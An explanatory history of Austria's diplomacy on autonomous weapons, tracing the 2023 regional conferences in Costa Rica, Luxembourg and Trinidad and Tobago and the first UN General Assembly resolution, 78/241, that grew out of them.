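# Austria and the regional conferences on autonomous weapons, 2023–2024

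## Why Austria looked beyond the Geneva talks, up to the end of 2022

Costa Rica, Luxembourg, Trinidad and Tobago, the Philippines and Sierra Leone each hosted a conference on autonomous weapons in 2023 or 2024. Austria hosted none of these, but its Foreign Ministry led the first UN General Assembly resolutions on the subject, which cited the conferences. In April 2024 the ministry also brought delegates from 144 states to Vienna for a meeting. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024), an article for the journal Ethik und Militär, the Austrian diplomat Andreas Bilgeri described this meeting as the culmination of the series.

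Alexander Kmentt, director of the ministry's disarmament department, was in charge of this work. He and his colleagues were reacting to the Geneva talks, which had begun in 2014 and produced eleven guiding principles but no binding rules by the end of 2022.

### The weapons and the proposed rules

States have never agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. In its submission to the UN Secretary-General, Austria (2024) described them as systems that, once activated, select targets and apply force without further human intervention. The simplest example is an old one, the anti-vehicle mine, which Al Qubaisi (2025), in *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI*, counts among the existing types. It explodes when something heavy enough sets it off. The soldier who lays it chooses the place but not the vehicle, so it will explode under a bus or a tank. Newer systems use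 sensors and software instead of a pressure plate, and some can travel in search of a target. The German research institute GIGA (2026) reports that autonomous weapons are in use in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan. UN documents call them "lethal" autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS. Austria would drop "lethal" because the laws of war protect civilians against injury as well as death.

Much of the diplomatic argument concerns how much control a person must keep over an autonomous weapon. Many governments and campaigners call their standard "meaningful human control", though they differ on what it requires. In Austria's version, the people using the weapon must understand how it works and assess the setting in which they will use it. Those two requirements lead to limits on how long the weapon operates, the area it covers, the number of attacks it may make and the kinds of target it may attack. The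 operator must also be able to foresee the effects well enough to judge them legally and morally. An ordinary road mine does badly on this test, even though its mechanism is well understood, because the soldier who buried it cannot control what drives past a month later.

The most widely supported proposal for new law is the "two-tier approach", which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Governments disagree about which weapons to prohibit. A narrow version would ban only weapons that nobody could use in compliance with international humanitarian law, the body of law that governs conduct in war. Austria would also ban systems that select and attack people in ways that violate human dignity.

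### How the Geneva talks work

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty that opened for signature in 1981. Its parties add protocols on particular kinds of weapon, such as blinding lasers, and could add one on autonomous weapons. The convention had 126 parties in late 2022. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) puts the number at 128 by November 2026.

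Christof Heyns, a UN human rights expert, first formally raised the subject with governments in 2013. CCW members took it up the next year, and in 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has met since 2017. Their main joint product is a list of eleven non-binding guiding principles from 2019. *Geopolitics and the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Kmentt, 2025) summarises them: humanitarian law applies in full to these weapons, and humans remain responsible for decisions to use them and accountable throughout the weapons' life cycle.

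The CCW decides by consensus, which a 2005 UN legal opinion defines as "the absence of objection rather than a particular majority", so a single state can block a proposal. Human Rights Watch, in *An Agenda for Action* (2022), traced the effect of this rule through three meetings. At the December 2021 conference to review the whole convention, a large majority wanted a legally binding instrument (a treaty or protocol). The Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of more than 100 states, called the need for one urgent. Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the opponents, and the conference told the expert group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures".

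The group's five-day session in March 2022 went worse. Russia refused to adopt the agenda, arguing that sanctions over its invasion of Ukraine kept its delegates from travelling to Geneva. Procedure took up two days, and the delegates met informally behind closed doors for the other three. In July, Russia and India tried to stop non-governmental organisations from commenting on the draft report. Most delegations wanted the group to meet for 20 days in 2023, but Russia and a few others opposed this.

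Human Rights Watch wanted governments to take the subject out of the CCW, and it chose its examples to make that case. But the tactics it described continued after its report. Arete News, in *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026), described Russia holding up the November 2026 review conference with a dispute over observers' rights.

Limited membership was the other weakness. *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, a list from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), shows that 67 of the UN's 193 members had not joined the convention as of March 2025. They included nine members of the Caribbean Community (CARICOM), among them the Bahamas, Barbados, Guyana and Haiti. Ethiopia, Ghana and Kenya were also outside, and Egypt and Nigeria had signed in the early 1980s but never ratified. In Southeast Asia, only Cambodia, Laos, the Philippines and Singapore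 belonged, which left out Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand. Non-members may attend as observers but have no part in the decisions. Even members do not always attend, since a small foreign ministry may have nobody to send to weeks of expert meetings in Switzerland. Kmentt remarked on how few countries of the Global South took part.

### What the General Assembly can and cannot do

In the General Assembly in New York, each of the 193 UN members has one vote and a majority decides, so neither Russia nor the United States can block a resolution alone. Draft resolutions on weapons go first to the Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, where all members debate and vote on them. The full Assembly then votes again.

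A General Assembly resolution, however, does not bind states as a treaty does. The Assembly can ask the Secretary-General for a report, put an item on its agenda or call a meeting, but it cannot make a government change its weapons programme. It can also start negotiations. In 2015, after a consensus-based conference on nuclear weapons had failed, 138 members voted for a working group on nuclear disarmament. The next year 123 voted to convene a conference to negotiate a ban. The nuclear-armed states did not take part in that conference, which adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in 2017 with one vote against.

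### Austria's disarmament diplomats

Austria knew that route well. It had been in the core group of states that steered the talks on the nuclear ban, the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. The landmine and cluster munitions treaties both followed failures by states to agree on a ban in the CCW, and governments prepared for each through a series of conferences in different countries. The landmine series went through Vienna, Bonn, Johannesburg and Brussels, and the cluster munitions series through Lima, Vienna and Wellington. The five meetings of 2023 and 2024 therefore had a clear model, although nobody had yet agreed to negotiate anything afterwards.

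Kmentt, a career diplomat, was one of the architects of the nuclear ban and spent a sabbatical in 2019–20 writing a book about it. In a personal essay in *Disarmament, arms control and non-proliferation*, Kmentt (2024) argued that neutrality gives Austria more room on these questions than NATO members have, because they must align their positions with the alliance, and especially with the United States. He qualified this with "perhaps" when he applied it to autonomous weapons. His department also had backing at home, where parliament passed a resolution in February 2021 for a ban on autonomous weapons without human control.

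That September the ministry held its first conference on the subject, online, over two afternoons. The Austrian Ministry for European and International Affairs wrote on its page for *Safeguarding Human Control over Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) that it wanted to contribute to "a successful and substantive outcome" of the expert group's work before the December review conference. Ministers and senior officials opened the event, and expert panels on law, ethics and security followed.

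*Austria's conference on autonomous weapons offers bold support for a ban* (Acheson and Pytlak, 2021) reports that Alexander Schallenberg, then Austria's foreign minister, hoped the event would be a first step in a longer process towards a treaty. Gilles Carbonnier of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called for binding rules and for a ban on weapons that target people, which he described as "death by algorithm". The official speakers were cautious about the choice of forum. New Zealand's disarmament minister wanted to give the CCW every possible opportunity, and Belgium, which chaired the expert group, called the convention the right place for the discussion. Wanda Muñoz, a disarmament consultant from a Latin American civil society network, went further, saying that like-minded countries should start a process elsewhere if the CCW failed.

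Three months later came the weak result of the review conference, and then the lost days of March 2022.

### The statement of 70 states

On 21 October 2022 Kmentt delivered a joint statement on autonomous weapons to the First Committee on behalf of 70 states. Stop Killer Robots, in *70 states deliver joint statement on autonomous weapons systems at UN* (2022), called it the first joint statement on the subject in the General Assembly and the largest by a cross-regional group in any UN discussion of the issue. In a written answer to parliament, Schallenberg (2023) reported that his ministry had initiated, drafted, coordinated and presented the statement.

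In Austria's *Joint Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), the signatories saw "an urgent need" to address the risks of these weapons through "appropriate rules and measures", and they wanted "internationally agreed rules and limits". They described growing agreement on the narrow two-tier approach of prohibiting weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law and regulating the rest. They praised the expert group's work and urged the CCW's parties "together with all UN Member States" to intensify their efforts. This extended the appeal to states outside the CCW but did not move the talks from Geneva.

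The text doesn't call for a treaty. It also omits the phrase "meaningful human control" and refers instead to "appropriate control, judgement and involvement", after conceding that states understand such terms differently. According to Article 36's *Ground-breaking UN joint statement on autonomous weapons* (2022), Austria drafted the text for broad appeal and left contentious questions open, including whether the outcome had to be a legal instrument and whether the CCW was the only way to get one. The vague wording helped attract a wide range of signatories. The United States and the United Kingdom, which had opposed a binding protocol ten months before, signed, as did France, Germany and many other NATO members. Costa Rica, Luxembourg, the Philippines and Sierra Leone, four of the five governments that would soon host conferences, also signed. The fifth, Trinidad and Tobago, did not, and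 neither did China, India, Israel or Russia.

Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for a treaty, thought the new group of states behind the statement mattered more than its wording, which seems right. The statement committed governments to little, since they could sign it and still oppose a treaty. Its support had gaps in the same regions as the CCW. Only four African states signed, along with one member of CARICOM (the Bahamas) and one Southeast Asian state (the Philippines). Six of the 70 signatories were not parties to the convention. If Austria wanted to show that the whole world cared about these weapons, most of the remaining work was in Africa, the Caribbean and Southeast Asia.

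### The argument over a second forum

Kmentt gave the fullest account of Austria's reasons later, after the General Assembly had adopted resolutions that needed defending, so his account is partly hindsight. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium*, his remarks to a regional security meeting in Asia, Kmentt (2026) said that a single forum "is not enough". He said Assembly debates "democratize" the subject because they include states that never joined the CCW or cannot afford to follow it. He argued that those states have a stake because autonomous weapons will be relatively cheap and spread easily.

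Kmentt also objected to how little the Geneva group could discuss. It looks mainly at humanitarian law, which applies in armed conflict. Police forces and border guards may use autonomous weapons too, and human rights law matters more in their work. The First Committee is the natural place to discuss the danger of an arms race, or of two automated systems escalating a clash before anyone can intervene. Finally, he wanted the Assembly to put pressure on the expert group by telling it what the wider membership expected.

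Some of the resistance came from governments that Austria might have counted on. CCW members privately told Human Rights Watch they feared that opening a second track would look like bad faith. They had spent years asking for progress in Geneva, and three new proposals had reached the expert group in March 2022. Russia raised the danger to the Geneva talks again in 2023, when it opposed Austria's first resolution.

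The military powers posed a harder problem. China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States all belong to the CCW and are comfortable there in large part because of its consensus rule. A rival process would give them less reason to bargain in Geneva, and a treaty written without them might bind mainly states that were never going to build the weapons.

Human Rights Watch replied by citing precedents. More than half of the states that held stocks of cluster munitions took part in the talks to ban them, and the landmine treaty has led to the destruction of over 55 million mines although China, Russia and the United States have not joined it. The nuclear ban is less encouraging, since no nuclear-armed state has joined. Kmentt argued on principle that a government that waits for everyone to agree accepts in the meantime weapons it believes to be illegal, and he called the insistence on universal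 consensus "disingenuous".

Much of the objection applies to a rival treaty negotiation, which could draw states away from the Geneva talks but which Austria had not proposed by the end of 2022. In a First Committee debate, every military power still takes part and loses only its ability to block. Austria had also not given up on the CCW. In May 2023 Schallenberg told parliament that his ministry was still seeking a stronger mandate for the expert group so that treaty negotiations could start there.

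### Plans for Costa Rica

When Kmentt spoke in New York, Costa Rica had already announced a regional conference on the social and humanitarian impact of autonomous weapons. The 70 states welcomed it in their statement, along with a Dutch conference on military uses of AI. According to ActuIA's *Report calls for new treaty to protect people from killer robots*, Costa Rica, the Philippines and Sierra Leone belonged in late 2021 to a "Group of 10" that wanted a binding instrument through the CCW. Three of the five later hosts therefore held this position before Austria took the subject to the General Assembly.

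Article 36 urged governments to use the Costa Rican meeting, and others like it, to work out what a treaty should contain. It argued that they should then choose, during 2023, between a free-standing negotiation and one with a UN mandate. The meeting was due to take place in San José on 23 and 24 February. Latin American and Caribbean states would adopt the Belén Communiqué there and call for a treaty, which the 70 states had not done.

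## The meetings in Costa Rica, Luxembourg and Trinidad and Tobago, February to September 2023

### Costa Rica, 23–24 February

Costa Rica's government organised the San José conference with FUNPADEM, a local non-governmental organisation. The delegates met just outside the capital in La Ribera de Belén, which gave the Belén Communiqué its name. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 200 organisations that want a treaty, had held a global meeting in Costa Rica shortly before. At the close of that meeting, Christian Guillermet-Fernández, Costa Rica's vice minister for multilateral affairs, told the campaigners, "We cannot wait any longer," according to Human Rights Watch (2023).

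Nearly every government in Latin America and the Caribbean sent delegates to the conference, and 13 countries from other regions came as observers. *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*, by Bonnie Docherty and Mary Wareham, published by the Harvard International Human Rights Clinic, lists them as Austria, Belgium, France, Germany, Ireland, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, the Philippines, Russia, Switzerland and the United States. Russia and the United States, which had resisted a treaty in Geneva, therefore heard the region's case directly.

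By Kmentt's account, eleven states put forward the first General Assembly resolution that autumn. Nine of them had been in San José: Austria and five other observers, along with Brazil, Costa Rica and Mexico. Sierra Leone and Sri Lanka had not. Their attendance doesn't show that the group formed there, since all nine belonged to the CCW and their diplomats could meet in Geneva at any time.

Mirjana Spoljaric Egger, the president of the ICRC, asked the delegates for "a strong regional commitment" to negotiate a treaty. The rules she proposed in *ICRC president statement to the Regional Conference* (2023) include bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people directly. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, sent a video message, according to The Tico Times' *Latin America warns of the urgent need for autonomous weapons legislation* (2023).

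In the communiqué, the governments committed themselves to "promote the urgent negotiation of an international legally binding instrument", with both prohibitions and regulations. They called it "paramount to maintain meaningful human control", a phrase absent from the 2022 joint statement. They also cited human rights law and the UN Charter, in addition to humanitarian law. Their commitment did not specify which weapons to prohibit, so it left open whether the treaty would include the ICRC's two proposed bans. The British association UNA-UK, in *33 states call for urgent negotiation of new international law* (2023), took the mention of prohibitions to suggest that the signatories wanted to ban systems that target humans. Some of them probably did, but the communiqué did not commit them to such a ban.

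The governments agreed to keep talking among themselves and to develop recommendations for the CCW and "other multilateral fora", but they did not choose a place to negotiate. Amnesty International's *More than 30 countries call for international legal controls on killer robots* (2023) welcomed this as a decision to work outside the CCW. That overstates it, because the communiqué kept the CCW as one of the forums. Article 36 was closer to the text in *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* (2023). It found no roadmap in the communiqué but thought that such a meeting made political work outside the CCW normal and brought in Caribbean states that had no seat there. Mexico and Trinidad and Tobago were more specific than the communiqué, welcoming possible action in the UN General Assembly or Human Rights Council.

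Reports differ on how many states attended the meeting and how many endorsed its text. Scoop's *NZ Killer Robots Campaign Welcomes Major Step Forward* (2023) lists 29 participants from the region but gives 33 endorsements. Its list omits Dominica, Grenada, Nicaragua, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. Adding those four gives 33, which is every independent state in Latin America and the Caribbean. The same 33 states make up the region's nuclear-weapon-free zone, according to its agency, OPANAL (2026). The four most likely endorsed the text without attending. This is uncertain, because Docherty and Wareham wrote that "nearly every country" in the region had endorsed it, while The Tico Times reported that representatives of 33 countries attended.

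Little is documented about Austria's part in the conference. Schallenberg told parliament that his ministry had participated actively, without saying what its delegates did there. As an observer from outside the region, Austria did not endorse the communiqué, but the text refers to its earlier work. According to The Costa Rica News' *Costa Rica Agrees on the Need to Regulate Autonomous Weapons*, the governments recalled that some of them had joined Austria's October 2022 statement in the General Assembly. They also recalled the draft protocol that a group of states had put to the CCW.

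It is harder to tell whether the San José conference influenced Austria. In March 2023 the ministry gave the Geneva expert group a paper with elements for a treaty. Its two-tier approach resembles the Belén formula, but Austria had already set out elements for prohibition and regulation in a 2022 joint paper with a group of 23 states. Austria had also already worked with a Latin American government, Panama, on a related subject. In September 2022 the two countries took a resolution on new military technologies to the Human Rights Council, which stated that a human must always decide on the use of force.

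### The Hague call and the American declaration

A week before the San José meeting, the Netherlands and South Korea had held a summit in The Hague on the responsible use of AI by armed forces. It closed on 16 February with a call to action that did not seek new law. The Dutch government published a list of 57 countries that endorsed the call. The United States proposed a political declaration the same day, also without seeking new law. The State Department described it as a set of non-binding guidelines on "best practices for responsible use of AI in a defense context".

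There is a reasonable case for starting with a political declaration. It needs no ratification, and governments that reject a treaty can still join it, including some that build the weapons. It can also cover military uses of AI that a treaty on autonomous weapons would leave out. The Hague call addressed a worry that armed forces have, warning that a military may fall behind its rivals if it adopts AI too slowly and may cause unintended harm if it adopts AI before enough testing.

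Docherty and Wareham, who both worked for Human Rights Watch, objected that the two texts let governments keep developing autonomous weapons as long as they follow existing law and their own procedures. They argued that voluntary measures suit governments that oppose a treaty but want to look active, and that the Dutch and American initiatives could encourage more investment in the weapons. They gave no evidence for the claim about investment, but their first objection is hard to dispute, since neither text would rule out any weapon that existing law permits.

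The Philippines, an observer at San José, took a position between the two. In its speech, published by the Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs as *Costa Rica Regional Conference on the Social and Humanitarian Impact*, it welcomed voluntary norms only so far as they "help bring us closer to legally binding frameworks". On that view, the guidelines are useful as a first step towards a treaty but harmful if governments treat them as a replacement for one.

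Schallenberg reported that Austria's delegates at The Hague stressed the need for international regulation and for broad agreement on it, building on the work of the Geneva expert group and other UN bodies. A year later, Bilgeri credited the American declaration in Ethik und Militär with adding "a dimension of practical implementation", but wrote that soft law would not be enough to prevent states from "pushing the boundaries further". Austria therefore had a reason to attend both February meetings, although only the second, in Costa Rica, endorsed its aim of a treaty.

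### Luxembourg, 25–26 April

The Luxembourg conference, by contrast, was meant to help the host government decide its own position on autonomous weapons. The government had set up a working group of several ministries for this in July 2022, and the Directorate of Defence stated the conference's role in its announcement, *Luxembourg Autonomous Weapons Systems Conference* (2023). The Directorate also wanted to raise public awareness, so attendance was free and anyone could watch online.

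Defence minister François Bausch opened the conference in Esch-sur-Alzette, a town in southern Luxembourg. The Luxembourg government (2023) counted about 200 people in the hall each day and 422 watching the livestream. In his keynote, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, asked how an algorithm could tell civilians from combatants. He argued for clear limits that states could follow in wartime and check that others were following.

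On the second day, 26 experts spoke on five panels about politics, military uses, regulation, technology and ethics. The military panel explained that armed forces want these systems because they let a small force do more, and because nobody wants to lose a technological race. Its members still asked for common definitions and clear limits. The regulation panel went further and supported a binding treaty that would include a ban on systems that automatically attack people. The engineers were more concerned with testing, and with attackers who might plant malicious software in a weapon before it entered service. According to Article 36's *Luxembourg Autonomous Weapons Systems Conference 2023* (2023), participants also discussed the claim that autonomous weapons might protect civilians better.

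Guillermet-Fernández and Mirjana Spoljaric of the ICRC continued the discussion from San José. Guillermet-Fernández told the conference that a treaty would need a strong consensus on human control. Spoljaric also attended, and Spoljaric (2023) warned of military interest in loosening the limits on what these weapons strike and where.

The conference does not appear to have adopted any text. The government's summary lists the panels, meetings with campaigners and expert-group delegations, and the launch of a public survey, but no declaration. Article 36 called the meeting "less ambitious" than San José but welcomed another discussion outside the CCW. Bilgeri later included it in the series of regional conferences. That description is loose because European governments did not meet there to agree on a common position, unlike the Latin American and Caribbean governments in February.

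The result was a national policy, which Bausch presented on 11 September after the cabinet had approved the working group's conclusions. Chronicle.lu (2023) reported that Luxembourg adopted the narrow two-tier approach. It dropped "lethal" from its definition, as Austria later would, but chose "appropriate human control" over "meaningful human control". The panel on regulation had supported a separate ban on weapons that target people, but Luxembourg's position did not include one.

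The Luxembourg government's and Article 36's accounts of the conference mention no Austrian speaker or delegate. In an answer to parliament a month later, Schallenberg listed The Hague and San José among the meetings his ministry had attended, but not Luxembourg. Austrian diplomats may still have been there, because several delegations to the Geneva expert group met on the sidelines and the Luxembourg government did not say which ones.

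### Port of Spain, 5–6 September

The Caribbean governments had a more basic difficulty because they were hardly present in Geneva. In July 2023 CARICOM's agency for crime and security, IMPACS, held a workshop in Trinidad to encourage them to join the CCW. Its director, Michael Jones, said that only four Caribbean members had done so. Only one of the four had ever attended a CCW meeting on autonomous weapons, as had one Caribbean observer state. "Our voices are not heard," the Jamaica Observer (2023) quoted Jones as saying.

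IMPACS then held the September conference with the office of Trinidad and Tobago's attorney general, Stop Killer Robots and Soka Gakkai International, a Buddhist organisation. Government delegates from across CARICOM attended, along with people from the Caribbean Court of Justice, the Regional Security System and the ICRC (CARICOM, 2023). Sir Ronald Sanders, an ambassador of Antigua and Barbuda, urged the region to consider a ban. His speech became *The Caribbean should ban lethal autonomous weapons*. Others were more guarded, including Barbados, which acknowledged that the weapons could bring a significant military advantage before raising the risk of losing human control.

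On the second day the delegates adopted the CARICOM Declaration on Autonomous Weapons Systems. It is more specific than the Belén Communiqué about what a treaty should prohibit. In the passage quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference* (2023), the declaration calls for a ban on "unpredictable or uncontrollable" systems that can use force without meaningful human control, and on systems "designed or employed to apply force against persons". States would regulate all other autonomous weapons.

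At the conference, Sophie Orr, the ICRC's regional director for the Americas, explained the reasoning behind the bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people. Orr's *Regulating autonomous weapons* (2023) defines a system as unpredictable if people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain its effects. Weapons that target people would be unacceptable even if their effects could be controlled, because the ICRC believes they take away the moral agency of those who use them and the dignity of those they are used against. The ICRC also finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which using these weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of breaking humanitarian law. A system that shoots down missiles could remain legal, but Orr wanted strict limits on where and for how long it operates, and human supervision with time to intervene.

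The two prohibitions closely match those the ICRC proposed in San José and repeated in Port of Spain, so the ICRC is a more obvious source for them than Austria. Austria's proposed ban, which depended on human dignity, was narrower.

The Declaration's distinctive part concerns crime. The governments wanted a treaty to address law enforcement, border security and "diversion", the leakage of weapons from lawful owners to armed groups or criminals. The host agency's work and the level of violence in the region help to explain this emphasis. Richards (2023), in *Caribbean Moving Against “Killer Robots”*, pointed to a surge in murders in Jamaica, Trinidad and Tobago, and the Bahamas. At the July workshop, Jones had compared autonomous weapons with privately made firearms, another technology that has reached criminals. Rules that applied only in armed conflict would miss much of this problem.

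Kmentt made a similar case in 2026, when he warned of a perhaps unprecedented risk that autonomous weapons would spread to non-state groups. This shared concern explains why Austria could expect Caribbean support in New York, but it was common among campaigners and governments by 2023, so it isn't evidence of who persuaded whom.

In the Declaration, the governments also asked international organisations, development partners and others for money, technical help and training so that CARICOM members could take part in the negotiations. They encouraged work on autonomous weapons in "the UN General Assembly and other inclusive multilateral forums", which was more direct than the wording agreed at San José. The governments were not giving up on the CCW, which IMPACS had urged its members to join only two months before.

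Maritza Chan Valverde, Costa Rica's ambassador to the UN in New York, presented the Belén Communiqué with Guillermet-Fernández in February and was one of the opening speakers in Port of Spain. Costa Rica therefore had a senior diplomat at all three meetings. Chan Valverde (2026) spoke as the foreign ministry's head of disarmament in *Arms Trade Treaty 12th Conference of States Parties*, so Costa Rica has kept this experience in the field. Other regional bodies also acted between February and September. Orr mentioned a resolution by the General Assembly of the Organization of American States and texts from Central America's integration system and its parliament.

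### The campaigners as co-organisers

Campaigners had a different role at each meeting. In San José they held their own event before speaking at the governments' conference, where Docherty presented for Human Rights Watch. In Luxembourg ten organisations took part in a consultation with the government. In Port of Spain, Stop Killer Robots and Soka Gakkai International were joint organisers, so they had a say in the event as well as a chance to speak at it.

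The CARICOM Declaration uses some of the organisers' vocabulary. The governments warned of "digital dehumanisation", which Stop Killer Robots had used as the title of its meeting in Costa Rica. They also called for "an intersectional approach" to discrimination, which considers how race, gender, class and other characteristics combine. Hayley Ramsay-Jones of Soka Gakkai International spoke on the second day in a session on "intersectional perspectives", according to the organisation's *SGI Joins CARICOM Conference on Autonomous Weapons* (2023). The organisers probably had some influence on these passages. However, the governments agreed on the text after a series of consultations, and the parts about gangs and borders match what IMPACS had said in July.

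The campaigners also produced much of the published record. Stop Killer Robots wrote one of the fullest accounts of the Declaration, and Richards's article came from a media project with Soka Gakkai International. Their quotations from the Declaration are good evidence of what the governments agreed to. But the campaigners had a strong interest in presenting the meeting as historic, so their praise is weaker evidence of how firmly those governments would pursue the Declaration.

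The sources do not show whether Austria attended the meeting in Port of Spain. CARICOM mentioned officials from observer countries without naming the countries, and neither Stop Killer Robots nor Richards mentioned an Austrian delegate or statement. Of the three meetings, the sources confirm Austrian participation only in the one in San José.

After the conference, Stop Killer Robots asked Caribbean governments to raise autonomous weapons in their speeches at the General Assembly and to promote, co-sponsor and vote for a resolution on the subject. Austria and its partners brought one to the First Committee the following month.

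## The first General Assembly resolution, October to December 2023

Governments held a first consultation on Austria's draft resolution in Geneva on 20 September, two weeks after the Port of Spain meeting. Austria's ambassador, Schweitzer, argued there that technology was advancing faster than the talks and that a resolution would give them new momentum. According to Stop Killer Robots' *UNGA Resolution on Autonomous Weapons Systems Gives States Historic Opportunity to #VoteAgainstTheMachine* (2023), ten other states had already agreed to sponsor the resolution: Belgium, Costa Rica, Germany, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, the Philippines, Sierra Leone, Sri Lanka and Switzerland.

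When Kmentt listed this cross-regional group in 2026, he named Brazil instead of Germany. The official list of sponsors includes Germany but not Brazil, which had chaired the Geneva expert group in 2022 and 2023 and voted for the resolution. By 2025 Austria was naming Brazil as a sponsor of a later resolution, so Kmentt may have been describing the group as it was by then. Brazil may also have helped draft the first resolution without sponsoring it.

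### The sponsors

Austria submitted the draft, numbered L.56, on 11 October. The catalogue entry for the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) lists 27 original sponsors. They include all five conference hosts: Costa Rica, Luxembourg, and Trinidad and Tobago, which had already held their meetings, and the Philippines and Sierra Leone, which had not. The Netherlands, which co-organised the Hague summit, was also a sponsor. Sixteen more states joined later, bringing the total to 43.

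More than half of the 43 sponsors were European. Eleven came from Latin America and the Caribbean, including five members of CARICOM (Antigua and Barbuda, the Bahamas, Barbados, Belize, and Trinidad and Tobago). Only one CARICOM member, the Bahamas, had signed Austria's joint statement a year earlier. The rise from one to five is the best sign that the Port of Spain meeting helped Austria, although campaigners were also lobbying Caribbean governments to co-sponsor. Two sponsors came from Africa and one from Southeast Asia, and neither region had yet held a conference.

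### The joint call of 5 October

Six days before Austria submitted the draft, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric jointly appealed for new law. In the ICRC's *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General and the President*, they asked states for "specific prohibitions and restrictions" on autonomous weapons. They wanted governments to open treaty negotiations and finish them by 2026, according to UN News' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Guterres had already proposed that date in his *New Agenda for Peace*, a policy paper published earlier that year.

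The Philippines, one of Austria's partners, also called for negotiations on binding rules. Its foreign secretary, Enrique Manalo, did so in a speech to the General Assembly in late September and announced a regional meeting for December, according to BusinessMirror (2023).

The resolution only recognises Guterres's efforts "within the new agenda for peace initiative" and omits both the demand and the date. South Korea voted in favour but warned the committee that "an arbitrary deadline would not be helpful", so a text with a deadline would probably have lost some votes. Governments had not opened negotiations by 25 August 2026, when Guterres and Spoljaric repeated their appeal, saying "Negotiations must begin now", according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026).

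### What the Assembly decided

The draft became resolution 78/241, with nine preambular paragraphs and four operative ones. In the first operative paragraph, the General Assembly stressed "the urgent need" to address the challenges of autonomous weapons, "in particular through" the Geneva expert group. In the second, it asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of states, including on "the role of humans in the use of force", and to report to its next session. In the third, it invited views from the ICRC, campaigners, scientists, industry and international organisations, to be reproduced in an annex to the report. In the fourth, it put "Lethal autonomous weapons systems" on its provisional agenda for 2024.

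In the resolution's seventh preambular paragraph, the Assembly acknowledged the "important contribution" of international and regional meetings such as the Hague summit and the conferences in Costa Rica, Luxembourg, and Trinidad and Tobago. It described the Costa Rican and Trinidadian conferences as regional, but not the one in Luxembourg.

The paragraph names the meetings but not the Belén Communiqué or the CARICOM Declaration, so a state could vote for the resolution without endorsing what governments had agreed there. The United States voted for it, although it told the committee that the time was not right to negotiate a treaty.

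### Comparison with the Belén and CARICOM texts

| Subject | Conference text | Resolution 78/241 |
|---|---|---|
| New treaty | Belén: "urgent negotiation of an international legally binding instrument" | No mention of negotiations |
| Human control | Belén: "paramount to maintain meaningful human control" | A request for views on "the role of humans in the use of force" |
| Prohibitions | CARICOM: bans on unpredictable or uncontrollable systems and on those used against people | None |
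| Applicable law | Belén: UN Charter, humanitarian law and human rights law | The same three |
| Spread of the weapons | CARICOM: diversion to armed groups and criminals | Concern about "proliferation, including to non-State actors" |
| Policing and borders | CARICOM: a treaty should address both | No mention |
| Forum | CARICOM: the General Assembly and other inclusive forums | The Geneva expert group "in particular", with an Assembly agenda item for 2024 |
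| Help for smaller states | CARICOM: money, technical help and training | No mention |

The resolution omits the main demand of both conferences. Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023) welcomed the resolution but conceded that it "does not go far enough to call for negotiations". Costa Rica and Trinidad and Tobago still sponsored it, evidently because they thought a weaker text with wide support was worth having or was the most they could get that year.

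The two clearest overlaps, on human rights law and on the spread of the weapons, are poor evidence that the conferences shaped the text. The sixth preambular paragraph cites Austria and Panama's 2022 Human Rights Council resolution, which predates all of these meetings. Concern about the weapons spreading to armed groups was just as widespread, and drafters who share a concern often write similar sentences independently.

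A phrase unique to one conference, such as "digital dehumanisation" or the CARICOM passage on diversion from lawful owners, would be stronger evidence, but the resolution contains neither. Even a borrowed phrase would show only where the wording came from. Proving that a conference changed Austria's mind would require successive drafts or testimony from someone who negotiated them.

The verbatim record (UN General Assembly, 2023) shows one change made during the drafting. Türkiye thanked the sponsors for amendments that emphasised the role of the CCW, but abstained because it still saw "a risk of creating a parallel and competing process". The sponsors had therefore moved towards governments that wanted to keep the subject in Geneva. The record does not show whether an earlier draft came any closer to the conferences' demand for a treaty.

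### Russia's objection

Russia told the committee that the draft was "aimed at undermining" the Geneva expert group, which it called "the only and best forum" for the subject. It argued that every important developer of the technology took part there and that the consensus rule protected their defence interests. It also rejected the draft's substance, saying that existing law covered autonomous weapons and needed no addition, and that the sponsors had ignored evidence that such weapons could make fewer errors than human operators.

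The sponsors had addressed the first point in the resolution, welcoming the expert group's "ongoing and valuable work" in the preamble and giving it the leading role in the first operative paragraph. When the committee voted on that paragraph separately, 154 states supported it, none opposed it, and Russia abstained. The sponsors had also partly addressed the benefits of the technology. The second preambular paragraph recognises that new technologies could "help to better protect civilians" in some circumstances, but it refers to emerging technologies in general, and Russia wanted the benefits of the weapons themselves recognised.

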